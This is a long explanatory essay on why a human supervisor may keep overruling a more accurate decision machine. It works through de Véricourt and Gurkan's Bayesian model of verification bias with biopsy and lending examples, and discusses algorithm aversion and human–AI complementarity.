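# Why a supervisor may keep overruling a more accurate machine, and whether the two together do better than either alone

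## The supervisor, the machine and what counts as a gain

In medicine, law and finance, a computer system often examines a case and recommends a decision, but a person makes the final decision. This person, the supervisor, may follow the recommendation or overrule it. Researchers in management science, economics, psychology and computer science study how well the supervisor learns to judge the machine's accuracy from experience, and whether the two together decide better than either would alone.

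The difficulty arises when a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, the removal of a small piece of tissue for examination. Her patient has a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can be a sign of prostate cancer. A machine has processed his records and recommends for or against the biopsy, and the doctor has formed her own opinion in the consulting room. Acting, in this setting, means taking the step that reveals the truth of a case, which here is ordering the biopsy. If she orders it, she learns whether he has cancer, and so whether the machine was right. If she sends him home, she learns neither.

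Now suppose that the machine makes fewer mistakes than she does, though she cannot know this at the start. Professionals go on doubting and overruling such systems, even though one would expect them to learn after many cases that the machine is more accurate. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled this situation mathematically and found conditions under which the supervisor never settles on either ignoring the machine or always following it. They explain this by which results she gets to see. According to ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, her trust does not change when the machine recommends a biopsy and she declines, because she learns nothing from the case.

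### Errors, base rates and the threshold for acting

The machine can miss a case that needs action or flag one that doesn't, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that it flags. Its specificity is the share of cases not needing action that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that need action.

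*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical prostate cancer test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. In the group tested, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. Out of 1,000 men, the test flags 40 of the 100 who have high-grade cancer and 90 of the 900 who don't. A flagged man therefore has about a 31% chance of high-grade cancer (40 in 130), and an unflagged man has about a 7% chance (60 in 870).

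Whether a 31% risk justifies a biopsy depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold probability of 10% and does a biopsy only when the risk is above it. That threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so she is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) calculate in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* that the factor would be four at a threshold of 20%. At either threshold, the doctor should biopsy the flagged men and not the others.

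The base rate can reverse that advice. A test's sensitivity and specificity generally stay stable, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, but the chance that a flagged patient has the disease changes with the disease's prevalence. If only 1% of the men had high-grade cancer, a man flagged by the same test would have about a 4% chance of having it, and a doctor would be right to overrule every flag.

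Thresholds also affect what one should count as good performance. Vickers and his co-authors score a test by its net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold, here 1/9. Their hypothetical test scores 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is worth as much as finding three cancers per hundred men without one unnecessary biopsy. Biopsying everybody scores zero at this threshold, and so does biopsying nobody. Plain accuracy ranks the options differently. The test is right about 850 men in 1,000, while a doctor who never ordered a biopsy would be right about 900. Experiments that score people and machines by accuracy therefore settle the practical question only where the two mistakes cost roughly the same.

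Suppose that doctors biopsy only the flagged men among the same 1,000. They find 40 cancers and 90 healthy men. Because all 130 were flagged, the test's sensitivity looks like 100% and its specificity looks like zero. This is called verification bias, and it arises when people judge a test or machine only by the cases somebody checked, and its own result influenced which cases those were. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the problem in PSA testing, where doctors usually recommend a biopsy only above a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml and so know little about the men below it. Computer scientists use a wider term, selective labels, for any data in which outcomes exist only for cases on which somebody took a particular decision. A supervisor's own opinion also influences which cases she checks, so the sample from which she judges the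 machine depends on how far she already trusts it.

### Revising a belief in log-odds

Bayes' rule is a way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form, it multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The prostate test flags 40% of men with cancer and 10% of men without, so the ratio for a flag is four. A flag therefore turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 4 to 9, which is the 31% probability from before.

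Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its opposite. They are zero at 50%, positive above and negative below, and each piece of evidence adds to them or subtracts from them. De Véricourt and Gurkan use log-odds to track the supervisor's belief about the machine. If b is the probability she assigns to the machine being better than she is, her log-odds are log(b / (1 − b)), and each case she verifies adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

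Suppose the supervisor knows that the machine is one of two types. The better type has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%; the worse type has 60% and 80%. She begins with a 50% belief that it is the better type. The machine flags a man, she orders the biopsy, and he has cancer. The better type would have flagged him with probability 0.8 and the worse with probability 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is 1.33 and its natural logarithm is 0.29. Her log-odds rise from 0 to 0.29, and her belief rises from 50% to 57%. The table shows the other possibilities from the same starting point.

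| Case | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, biopsy finds cancer | 0.8 / 0.6 | +0.29 | 57% |
| Flag, biopsy finds none | 0.1 / 0.2 | −0.69 | 33% |
| No flag, biopsy finds cancer | 0.2 / 0.4 | −0.69 | 33% |
| No flag, biopsy finds none | 0.9 / 0.8 | +0.12 | 53% |
| No biopsy | none | 0 | 50% |

With these figures, one false alarm outweighs two confirmed cancers. She is reasoning correctly and isn't being especially harsh on machines, because among the flagged cases a false alarm distinguishes the two types better than a confirmed cancer does. Her prior belief, held before she sees any cases, only sets the starting point. A supervisor who began at 90% would have log-odds of 2.20 and would need four false alarms in a row to drop below even odds.

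The drift is the average change per case. If it stays positive, she moves towards certainty that the machine is better, and if it stays negative, towards certainty that it is not. But her decisions to act determine how often each row of the table comes up, and those decisions depend on her current belief. The drift can therefore change as she learns, which makes it possible for her to hesitate forever.

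### Two standards for the pair

Overruling the machine does harm only if it makes the pair's decisions worse, and "worse" needs a comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two comparisons. Augmentation means that the pair performs better than the person alone, whether or not it beats the machine. Complementarity, which they call synergy, means that the pair performs better than both the person alone and the machine alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual condition for complementarity in terms of loss, where lower is better. The pair's loss must be strictly lower than the loss of either partner alone.

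Vaccaro and her co-authors discuss an experiment in which participants had to pick out fake hotel reviews. They saw the machine's prediction for each review and, in some cases, a description of how accurate it was on reviews of that type. People alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 69%. The machine's help raised participants' accuracy by fourteen points, which is clear augmentation, but not complementarity, because they would have done better still by leaving the decision to the machine. With photographs of birds, the same design did produce complementarity, with 81% for people, 73% for the machine and 90% for the pair.

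The first pattern is more typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled recent experiments with generative AI and found that, on average, the pair beats the person alone but does worse than the better of the two. Augmentation can still be the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, add the terms "impairment", for advice that makes the person's decisions worse, and "automation", for cases where the machine should decide alone.

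The difference between the pair and the machine comes entirely from overruling. Some of it corrects the machine's errors, and some of it replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision. Counting both per hundred cases,

pair's accuracy = machine's accuracy + errors corrected − errors added.

For the hotel reviews, the participants added four more errors per hundred than they corrected. For the birds, they corrected seventeen more per hundred than they added. The machine was wrong 27 times in a hundred, so they must have caught at least seventeen of those 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the machine overall are also better at telling when to trust it, but two tasks cannot establish this.

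How much a pair could gain depends on whether its members err on the same cases. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) describes the best case, in which the person takes all the correct advice and none of the wrong, so the pair is right whenever either partner is. In the worst case she does the reverse, and the pair is right only when both partners are. If people and machine had erred independently on the hotel reviews, the pair would have been right about 88% of the time in the best case and about 40% in the worst. A machine whose errors differ more from human errors makes the best case better and the worst case worse, so more depends on the supervisor's judgement about when to overrule.

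That judgement can rest on private information, facts about a case that she has and the machine lacks. A doctor may notice that a patient looks exhausted when the records do not mention it. But the recommendation already reflects some of what she knows. If the machine has used a blood test and she then adjusts for the same test, she counts it twice. Amin and colleagues study this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. It means treating the machine's advice as independent of one's own evidence when both rest partly on the same facts.

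The person's skill and the machine's mix of errors also matter. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which volunteers judged from video clips whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or stalled, first alone and then with advice from one of three simulated machines. The machines were equally accurate but differed in their balance of false alarms and misses. Novices improved without reaching the machine's accuracy, while highly proficient volunteers could generally tell when to follow it. Volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they found it easier to reject the advice of a machine that missed fewer stalls but raised more false alarms, and their accuracy rose.

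Counting right and wrong overrulings can mislead when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy when she thinks the chance of high-grade cancer is at least 10%, which implies that she considers one missed cancer as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. She orders biopsies for ten men the machine didn't flag, and one turns out to have high-grade cancer. She has corrected one error and added nine, but by her own weighting the result is neither better nor worse than the machine's.

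### Aversion and appreciation

The usual explanation for overruling is that people dislike algorithms. The idea is old. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical prediction with clinical judgement in a 1954 book, and experts whose forecasts the formulas had beaten were sceptical. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the tendency its current name, defining it as choosing a human forecaster over a superior algorithm. In the paper's five studies, participants became less willing to bet on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, and mistakes, even when it had beaten the human.

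Later writers often cite that result as proof of a general distrust. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that in the control groups, where participants had seen no forecasts, people chose the algorithm more often than the human. In their own experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, against 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters. A supervising doctor is experienced and must choose between the machine's judgement and her own, so the effect may not carry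 over to her.

Larger bodies of evidence also show both tendencies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* is a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies. MIT Sloan reports that it found people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pooled two decades of experiments on consumers, found a slight average aversion (d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation) that depended strongly on context. An effect that small is weak evidence that dislike alone keeps professionals overruling a better machine.

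Dislike of algorithms and missing outcomes also lead to different predictions. A supervisor who merely lacked outcomes should come to follow the better machine once she is shown the truth of every case, including those in which she did not act, while one who dislikes algorithms may go on overruling it. Laboratory experiments and studies of professionals provide evidence on which of these happens, and records of working systems and pooled studies provide evidence on whether overruling improves the results.

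## A model in which the supervisor never finds out that the machine is better

De Véricourt and Gurkan (*Management Science*, online May 2023, in print January 2026) prove that a supervisor may keep overruling a better machine forever, even if she has no bias against machines. In their model, she makes the best decision she can in every case and revises her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule whenever she sees an outcome.

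The model's results hold for any accuracies that meet its assumptions. The figures below describe an invented biopsy decision, used to make the steps easier to check.

### The machine's type and the supervisor's decision

In each case, acting is either right or wrong, and the supervisor has two signals about which it is. She sees whether the machine flags the case and whether her own examination leaves her concerned. The machine is either a better type or a worse type and never changes. She knows the base rate, her own sensitivity and specificity, and those of both types, but not which type she has. Her belief that it is the better one is again b. The model assumes that her errors and the machine's are independent once the truth of the case is fixed. Among men with cancer, for example, the machine is as likely to miss the ones she catches as the ones she misses.

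Suppose that 10% of the men have high-grade cancer and that she orders a biopsy when the risk is at least 15%. Her sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Both are 95% for the better type of machine and 70% for the worse type. Without a machine, she would put the risk at 31% for a man who concerned her and 2.7% for a man who didn't, so she would biopsy only the men who concerned her.

When she and the machine agree, she does what both signals indicate. When they disagree, the right decision depends on the machine's type.

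| Signals | Risk if the machine is the better type | Risk if it is the worse type |
|---|---|---|
| She is concerned, the machine doesn't flag | 2.3% | 16.0% |
| She is unconcerned, the machine flags | 34.5% | 6.1% |

With a threshold of 15%, she should follow the better type and overrule the worse type in both rows. De Véricourt and Gurkan make this a condition of their model and call it substitution, meaning that only the better type should replace her judgement.

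With these accuracies and a 15% threshold, the substitution condition holds only for base rates between about 9.3% and 23.2%. At a base rate of 5%, a man who concerned her but whom the worse type left unflagged would have a risk of only 8%, so she should not order a biopsy even if the machine is the worse type. The condition also means that her private information is never strong enough to justify overruling the better type, so the model cannot explain overruling that improves on the better machine.

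### Three regions of belief

Since she doesn't know the type, she averages over both, using her belief as the weight. When the machine flags a man who doesn't concern her, the odds that he has cancer are

p/(1 − p) × (1 − αH)/βH × [bαB + (1 − b)αW] / [b(1 − βB) + (1 − b)(1 − βW)].

Here p is the base rate, α is sensitivity and β is specificity. H, B and W stand for the human supervisor, the better type and the worse type. The first factor gives the odds before any examination, the second adjusts them for her lack of concern, and the third adjusts them for the flag. The more confident she is that the machine is the better type, the more a flag raises the odds. In the example, the odds reach her threshold of 15 to 85 when b is about 0.66. If b is higher, a flag is enough for a biopsy even if she sees nothing wrong.

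When a man concerns her but the machine doesn't flag him, the odds are

p/(1 − p) × αH/(1 − βH) × [b(1 − αB) + (1 − b)(1 − αW)] / [bβB + (1 − b)βW].

These fall as her belief rises, because the missing flag reassures her more. They drop below the threshold when her belief reaches about 0.06. If her belief is lower than that, her own concern is enough for a biopsy whatever the machine recommends.

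She therefore follows the machine in every case if her belief is above 0.66, and her own judgment in every case if it is below 0.06. In between, she orders a biopsy only if the machine flags the man and he also concerns her, so she overrules the machine only by sending home men it has flagged. A supervisor who minded missed cancers more would, in this middle range, order a biopsy if either the machine flagged the man or he concerned her. With the accuracies used here, that switch happens when her threshold drops below the base rate.

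Since only the cases in which she acts change her belief, each region supplies her with different evidence.

### Learning under a fixed rule

Before they let her decisions depend on her belief, de Véricourt and Gurkan work out what she would learn if she stuck to one rule forever. Their Theorem 1 covers a supervisor who always follows herself and merely watches the machine. She orders a biopsy whenever she is concerned, and then compares the result with the machine's recommendation. If the machine is the better type, the drift in her log-odds is

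drift = p αH D₁ + (1 − p)(1 − βH) D₀,

where

D₁ = αB log(αB/αW) + (1 − αB) log((1 − αB)/(1 − αW)),

D₀ = βB log(βB/βW) + (1 − βB) log((1 − βB)/(1 − βW)).

D₁ is the average evidence from a biopsy that finds cancer, and D₀ is the average evidence from one that doesn't. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another, and a result called Gibbs' inequality guarantees that it is positive whenever the two sets differ. The drift is therefore positive for a better machine, and the same argument makes it negative for a worse one. Over enough cases she becomes certain of the truth. (The online appendix misprints this formula, repeating a logarithm where two different ones belong.)

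In the example, D₁ and D₀ both equal 0.20. She biopsies 26% of the men, so her log-odds rise by about 0.052 per case on average. She still sees no outcome for the other 74%, but this does no harm because the machine's recommendation did not influence which men she biopsied.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite rule, under which she always follows the machine. Now she biopsies only flagged men, so she can see only two kinds of result, hits and false alarms. With a better machine, the drift is

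drift = p αB log(αB/αW) + (1 − p)(1 − βB) log((1 − βB)/(1 − βW)).

The first term is positive because the better type produces more hits, and the second is negative because it produces fewer false alarms. In the example, a hit adds 0.305 to her log-odds and a false alarm subtracts 1.792, so one false alarm cancels about six hits. The better machine produces 9.5 hits and 4.5 false alarms in every hundred cases, or about two hits per false alarm, so the drift is −0.052 per case. If she followed this machine long enough, she would become certain that it was the worse type, although it makes a quarter as many errors as she does.

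The outcome depends on the base rate, because hits become more common as cancer does. Setting the drift to zero gives the critical base rate for a better machine:

pB = (1 − βB) log((1 − βW)/(1 − βB)) / [(1 − βB) log((1 − βW)/(1 − βB)) + αB log(αB/αW)].

This comes to 0.0896/(0.0896 + 0.2901), or about 23.6%. If more than 23.6% of the men had cancer, hits would outweigh false alarms and she would come to trust the machine. The worse type of machine also has a critical base rate, about 71.5% in the example, above which it produces enough hits to convince her that it is the better type.

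Both critical rates depend only on the accuracies of the two types, not on the supervisor's own skill or threshold. A more specific machine has a lower critical rate. If the better type's specificity were 99% instead of 95%, its critical rate would fall to about 10.5%. Each false alarm would then count even more heavily against the machine, but she would see far fewer of them.

### Hesitating forever over a better machine

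In the full model, the supervisor follows the machine when her belief that it is better is high, and follows her own judgment when that belief is low. By Theorem 3, if the machine really is better, her belief rises and falls forever without settling when the base rate is at or below the critical value, and converges to certainty that the machine is better when the base rate is above it.

The example has a base rate of 10%, well below 23.6%. Suppose she starts with a belief of 90%. When the machine flags a man who doesn't concern her, she estimates his risk at 26% and orders the biopsy. The machine raises a false alarm about once in 22 cases. One false alarm divides her odds by six, from 9 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, which lowers her belief to 60%. The next time the machine flags a man who doesn't concern her, she estimates his risk at only 14% and sends him home. She has started to overrule the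 machine, and she won't find out whether it was right about him.

Her belief then tends to recover. In the middle region she biopsies a flagged man only if he concerns her too, which screens out most of the machine's false alarms. She sees 7.6 hits and 0.9 false alarms per hundred cases, or more than eight hits per false alarm, which exceeds the six needed for her belief to rise. The rise is slow. Her log-odds increase by about 0.007 per case on average, so they take about 140 cases to rise by one. If she recovers enough to follow the machine again, she sees all its false alarms and her belief starts to fall once more.

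With bad luck, her belief that the machine is good can fall further. Two more false alarms in quick succession would reduce it from 60% to 4%, and she would then rely only on her own judgment. She now biopsies men who concern her even when the machine hasn't flagged them, and finds that the machine was nearly always right not to flag them. While she ignores its advice, the machine proves right in 24.7 of every hundred cases and wrong in 1.3. Her log-odds that it is good rise by about 0.052 per case, faster than at any higher level of belief.

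The proof of Theorem 3 generalises this pattern. Her belief drifts up when it is low and down when it is high, except that exactly at the critical rate the drift at high belief is zero. Whenever her belief leaves the middle region, it therefore returns after a finite number of cases, whatever the drift within that region. This holds for any starting belief, so a supervisor who begins with 99% confidence in the machine ends up hesitating like one who begins with 1%.

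Above the critical base rate, the drift is positive at both ends. She may still lose confidence many times, but she always returns to following the machine, and each time there is a fixed chance that she will never stop again. Eventually she follows it for good, and her belief rises to certainty.

### Settling on a worse machine

Theorem 4 covers a machine of the worse type. If the base rate is at or below the machine's critical base rate, the supervisor learns the truth. If it is higher, her belief settles either on the truth or on the mistaken conclusion that the machine is better, each with positive probability.

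A high base rate is unusual in screening but common in lending. Suppose that 80% of loan applicants would repay, that a lender approves a loan when repayment is at least 80% likely, and that the accuracies are as before. Lending counts as acting here, because the lender sees whether an applicant repays only if she makes the loan. The middle region disappears when her threshold equals the base rate and her sensitivity equals her specificity, so this lender follows the machine when her belief is above 40% and her own judgment when it is below.

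In every hundred applications, the worse machine recommends 56 loans that borrowers would repay and 6 that they wouldn't. That is more than nine repaid loans for each default, so her log-odds rise by about 0.064 per case while she follows it. The machine also rejects 24 people who would have repaid. She could tell from these errors that it is the worse machine, but she never sees them because she doesn't lend to those people.

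If her belief falls below 40%, she lends on her own judgement, including to some of the people the machine would reject. She then sees how often the machine is wrong, and her log-odds fall by about 0.22 per case. Her belief now tends to move away from 40% on either side, so where it ends depends on chance and where it started. A standard bound for random walks shows that a lender who begins at 90% has at least a 66% chance of following the worse machine forever. Her threshold implies that a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one. At that ratio, following the machine costs her 50% more than ignoring it would.

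The two theorems together give the following results for machines with the accuracies in the example.

| Base rate | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 23.6% | She hesitates forever | She learns the truth |
| 23.6% to 71.5% | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
| Above 71.5% | She learns the truth | She may settle on the truth or on the error |

To move down this table, the doctor needs a higher biopsy threshold as well as a higher base rate of cancer among her patients. If she orders biopsies at a 15% risk, substitution fails once the base rate passes 23.2%, just short of the critical 23.6%, so she hesitates forever over the better machine at every base rate the model allows. At a base rate of 30%, her threshold would have to be between about 20% and 42%.

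### The evidence in unchecked cases

The model assumes that a case without a biopsy leaves her belief unchanged, though strictly, Bayes' rule would change it. The better type flags 14 men in a hundred and the worse type flags 34, so every unflagged man is some evidence that she has the better type, even if nobody finds out whether he is ill. The table shows how strong this evidence is when she follows a better machine.

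| What she observes | Probability, better type | Probability, worse type | Contribution to the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, biopsy finds cancer | 9.5% | 7% | +0.029 |
| Flag, biopsy finds none | 4.5% | 27% | −0.081 |
| No flag, no biopsy | 86% | 66% | +0.228 |

All three rows add up to +0.176, which would lead her steadily to the truth. Without the last row, the total is −0.052, and she drifts towards the false belief. This can happen because Gibbs' inequality guarantees a positive drift only if the sum covers everything she could observe. When the supervisor follows her own judgment, the omission is harmless, because she sees the machine's recommendation for every man she biopsies, whether or not it flagged him. When she follows the machine, she omits exactly the cases in which it recommended against acting.

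The version of this calculation in the online appendix also uses the supervisor's own opinion of each unflagged man, which raises the missing term only from 0.228 to 0.229. De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove in the appendix that a supervisor who gave unchecked cases their full weight would always learn the machine's type.

The missing term also limits which machines can cause the problem. If the better type flagged at least as many cases as the worse one, flagged cases alone would give a drift of zero or more, so her belief could not drift down while she followed the machine. A better machine can therefore leave her hesitating forever only if it is better partly because it flags fewer cases.

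De Véricourt and Gurkan take their name for this kind of learning from the study of medical tests. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978 as work-up bias, and in 1983 Begg and Greenes introduced the term "verification bias" and proposed a correction. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates the correction with an invented screening study of 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. A researcher who used only the biopsied patients would calculate that the scan had a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60).

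The correction assumes that within each group, the patients without a biopsy are like those with one. Two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans (67) and one-eighth of the 400 normal scans (50) would then belong to patients with the disease. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%, so the scan is specific but not very sensitive, the reverse of how it looked before the correction.

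This method requires biopsies of some patients with normal scans, and it becomes unreliable when those biopsies find few cancers. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. A supervisor who always follows the machine has no biopsies of unflagged men, so she cannot apply the correction.

Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias the researchers had not recognised, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. The bias remains common in studies of AI, though researchers now tend to report it. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (January 2026) names it as the main limitation of the evidence. Only seven of the review's 13 studies used a cancer registry to follow up women with negative screens. In a study of thyroid nodules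 (lumps in a gland in the neck), the machine identified all 48 cancers that surgery had confirmed. But surgeons had removed and examined only 73 of the 1,009 nodules, and *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* (2026) warns that the 100% sensitivity applies only to that group.

In studies like these, the bias distorts a single estimate, made after the data have been collected. The supervisor's estimate, by contrast, affects which cases she checks next, and the results can correct a bad estimate. This happens when a low opinion of the better machine leads her to check unflagged men. But a bad estimate can also persist, as when the lender trusts the worse machine and never tests its rejections.

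She could escape this by checking some cases purely to learn. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) attributes the lasting uncertainty to verification bias combined with a lack of such exploration. In the example, to stop her belief from drifting down while she follows the better machine, the doctor would have to biopsy about 20% of the unflagged men at random. She might refuse, because that would mean about 176 extra biopsies per thousand patients to find one cancer. De Véricourt and Gurkan assume that high stakes keep her attention on the patient in front of her. Given these numbers, that assumption is reasonable for biopsies, but it is weaker where checking is easy or the truth emerges anyway, for example when an untreated illness soon produces symptoms.

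### What the hesitation costs

A threshold of 15% means she considers a missed cancer as bad as 5.67 unnecessary biopsies (0.85/0.15). The table lists the expected loss per case in each region for a machine of the better type, with one unnecessary biopsy as the unit.

| Her belief | Rule | Drift per case | Missed cancers per 1,000 men | Unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 men | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
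| Above 0.66 | Follow the machine | −0.052 | 5 | 45 | 0.073 |
| 0.06 to 0.66 | Both must agree | +0.007 | 24 | 9 | 0.145 |
| Below 0.06 | Follow herself | +0.052 | 20 | 180 | 0.293 |

When a biopsy requires both the supervisor and the machine to agree, the pair's errors do twice as much harm in total as the machine's alone, by the supervisor's own weighting of missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies. Per thousand men, the pair orders 36 fewer unnecessary biopsies than the machine alone but misses 19 more cancers.

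The drifts also limit how much time she can spend in each region. Her belief never settles, so its rises and falls must cancel out over a long series of cases. She therefore leaves the decision to the machine in between 12% and 50% of cases and overrules it in between 5% and 11%. The pair shows augmentation without complementarity, because its average cost, between 0.136 and 0.183, is well below her cost of 0.293 without the machine but roughly twice the machine's cost of 0.073.

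De Véricourt and Gurkan nevertheless present their findings as "a novel explanation for human–machine complementarity". Their model explains why a person and a machine may keep working together indefinitely, with neither taking over. It cannot explain why the pair would outperform a machine that is better than the person, because the model assumes substitution, which rules that out.

Combining the two signals does help in a weaker sense. Suppose she believes there is a 50% chance that the machine is of the better type, and that this is a fair estimate because half of all such machines are. The average loss per case would be 0.257 if she always followed the machine, 0.293 if she always followed her own signal, and 0.224 if she required both to agree. She is therefore right to insist on agreement, given her belief. Her mistake is to still hold that belief after thousands of cases, which should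 have moved her towards certainty.

Scoring decisions by plain accuracy would hide the loss. In the middle region, the pair makes 33 errors per thousand men and the better machine makes 50, so the pair is right 96.7% of the time and the machine 95%. Researchers would count this as complementarity, even though the pair misses nearly five times as many cancers as the machine.

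## How mistrust and neglected cases change the model's result

The supervisor in the basic model does not mistrust machines. De Véricourt and Gurkan also analyse what happens if she does, and they formally define mistrust in two ways. She may give too much weight to her own judgement when she decides, or to the machine's errors when she learns. In another variant, neither type of machine should replace her judgement. In a further variant, she also learns from the men nobody biopsied, and she no longer hesitates endlessly.

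The numbers again come from the biopsy example. The base rate is 10% and the biopsy threshold is 15%. Sensitivity and specificity are both 80% for the doctor, 95% for the better type of machine and 70% for the worse type.

### Leaning on her own judgement

In the basic model, she combines her opinion with the machine's recommendation by Bayes' rule. Theorem 5 replaces this with a weighted average, which statisticians call an opinion pool. She estimates the risk as

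λ × (risk given her own opinion alone) + (1 − λ) × (risk given the machine's recommendation alone)

and acts if the result reaches her threshold. A larger λ means more mistrust. She still revises her belief about the machine as before.

Suppose a man concerns her but the machine, which she knows to be the better type, doesn't flag him. His risk is 31% based on her opinion alone and 0.6% based on the missing flag alone. With λ = 0.45, the weighted average is 14.2%, so she sends him home. With λ = 0.50, it is 15.7%, so she overrules the machine.

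The theorem covers weights λ at which she would still follow a machine she knew to be the better type and ignore one she knew to be the worse type. In the example, these run only from 0.40 to 0.48, but small changes within this range greatly affect her decisions. At λ = 0.41, she follows the machine in every case once her belief that it is better exceeds 14%, while at λ = 0.47, she waits until it exceeds 86%. Her belief still ends up exactly where it would without mistrust. She hesitates forever over a better machine, and the critical base rate is still 23.6%. The proof needs only that both belief thresholds lie strictly between 0 and 1, because she then still follows the machine at high belief and herself at low belief.

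If the doctor's biopsy threshold is 10% instead of 15%, no weight meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem does not apply. When the threshold is 15% and the machine is better, the basic model's drift formulas give the following results for weights outside the range.

| Weight on her own judgement | Rule at low belief | Rule at high belief | Her belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Follow the machine | Follow the machine | Certain that it is the worse type |
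| 0.31 to 0.40 | Both must agree | Follow the machine | Never settles |
| 0.40 to 0.48 (Theorem 5) | Follow herself | Follow the machine | Never settles |
| 0.48 to 0.81 | Follow herself | Either is enough | Never settles |
| Above 0.81 | Follow herself | Follow herself | Certain that it is the better type |

So the hesitation persists over a wider range than the theorem covers. Above 0.81, however, the doctor biopsies every man who concerns her and nobody else. By Theorem 1 she then learns that the machine is better, but she keeps overruling it, and seeing more outcomes would not change her decisions. A researcher who saw only those decisions might conclude that she had never learned, and would have to ask her how accurate she thought the machine was to discover that she had.

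### Counting the machine's errors too heavily

In Theorem 6 the supervisor decides as she does in the basic model, but her learning is biased against the machine. Whenever the machine turns out to be wrong, she multiplies the evidence against it by a factor μ > 1, but she gives its correct recommendations their proper weight.

This kind of mistrust can change where her belief ends up. In the basic model, the results a doctor sees while following her own judgement restore some of her confidence in the better machine. If μ is large enough, the same results lower it further. The critical value of μ makes the drift in this region zero:

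pαH[αB log(αB/αW) + μ(1 − αB) log((1 − αB)/(1 − αW))] + (1 − p)(1 − βH)[βB log(βB/βW) + μ(1 − βB) log((1 − βB)/(1 − βW))] = 0.

In the example, the solution is μ = 3.24, which means the supervisor can overcount errors by a factor of 3.24 before they outweigh the better machine's correct recommendations. Among the cases she checks, the machine makes 19 correct recommendations for every error. An error at its proper weight cancels about 5.9 correct recommendations, so the limit is 19/5.9.

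Below that value she hesitates forever, as she would without mistrust. Above it she becomes certain that the better machine is the worse type and rejects it for good. The pair then performs exactly as she would alone, so even augmentation is lost. The average loss is 0.293 per case (counting an unnecessary biopsy as 1), compared with at most 0.183 when she keeps hesitating.

A factor of 3.24 is a strong bias because it applies to logarithms. A single error divides her odds by about 330 instead of by 6. The factor would have to exceed 10 for her to permanently reject a machine with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. Mild mistrust is therefore unlikely to make her permanently reject a very accurate machine, if the model is right about everything else.

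Milder mistrust can still prevent learning when the base rate is higher. If 30% of the men had cancer and the doctor's threshold were high enough for the model to apply, an unbiased doctor would come to trust the better machine, but one who counted errors at 1.4 to 3.2 times their proper weight would hesitate forever.

Mistrust can also help a lender judge machines correctly. An unbiased lender in the earlier example may settle on trusting the worse machine because she never sees the errors in its rejections. If she instead counts a machine's errors at more than 1.6 times their proper weight, the defaults she does see are enough to make her reject the worse machine. She also learns to trust a better machine as long as the factor stays below 3.2.

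### When both signals are useful

Theorem 7 drops the substitution condition, which ruled out any gain from combining the supervisor's judgement with the better machine's. One type of machine is now more sensitive and the other more specific, and her judgement is useful alongside either.

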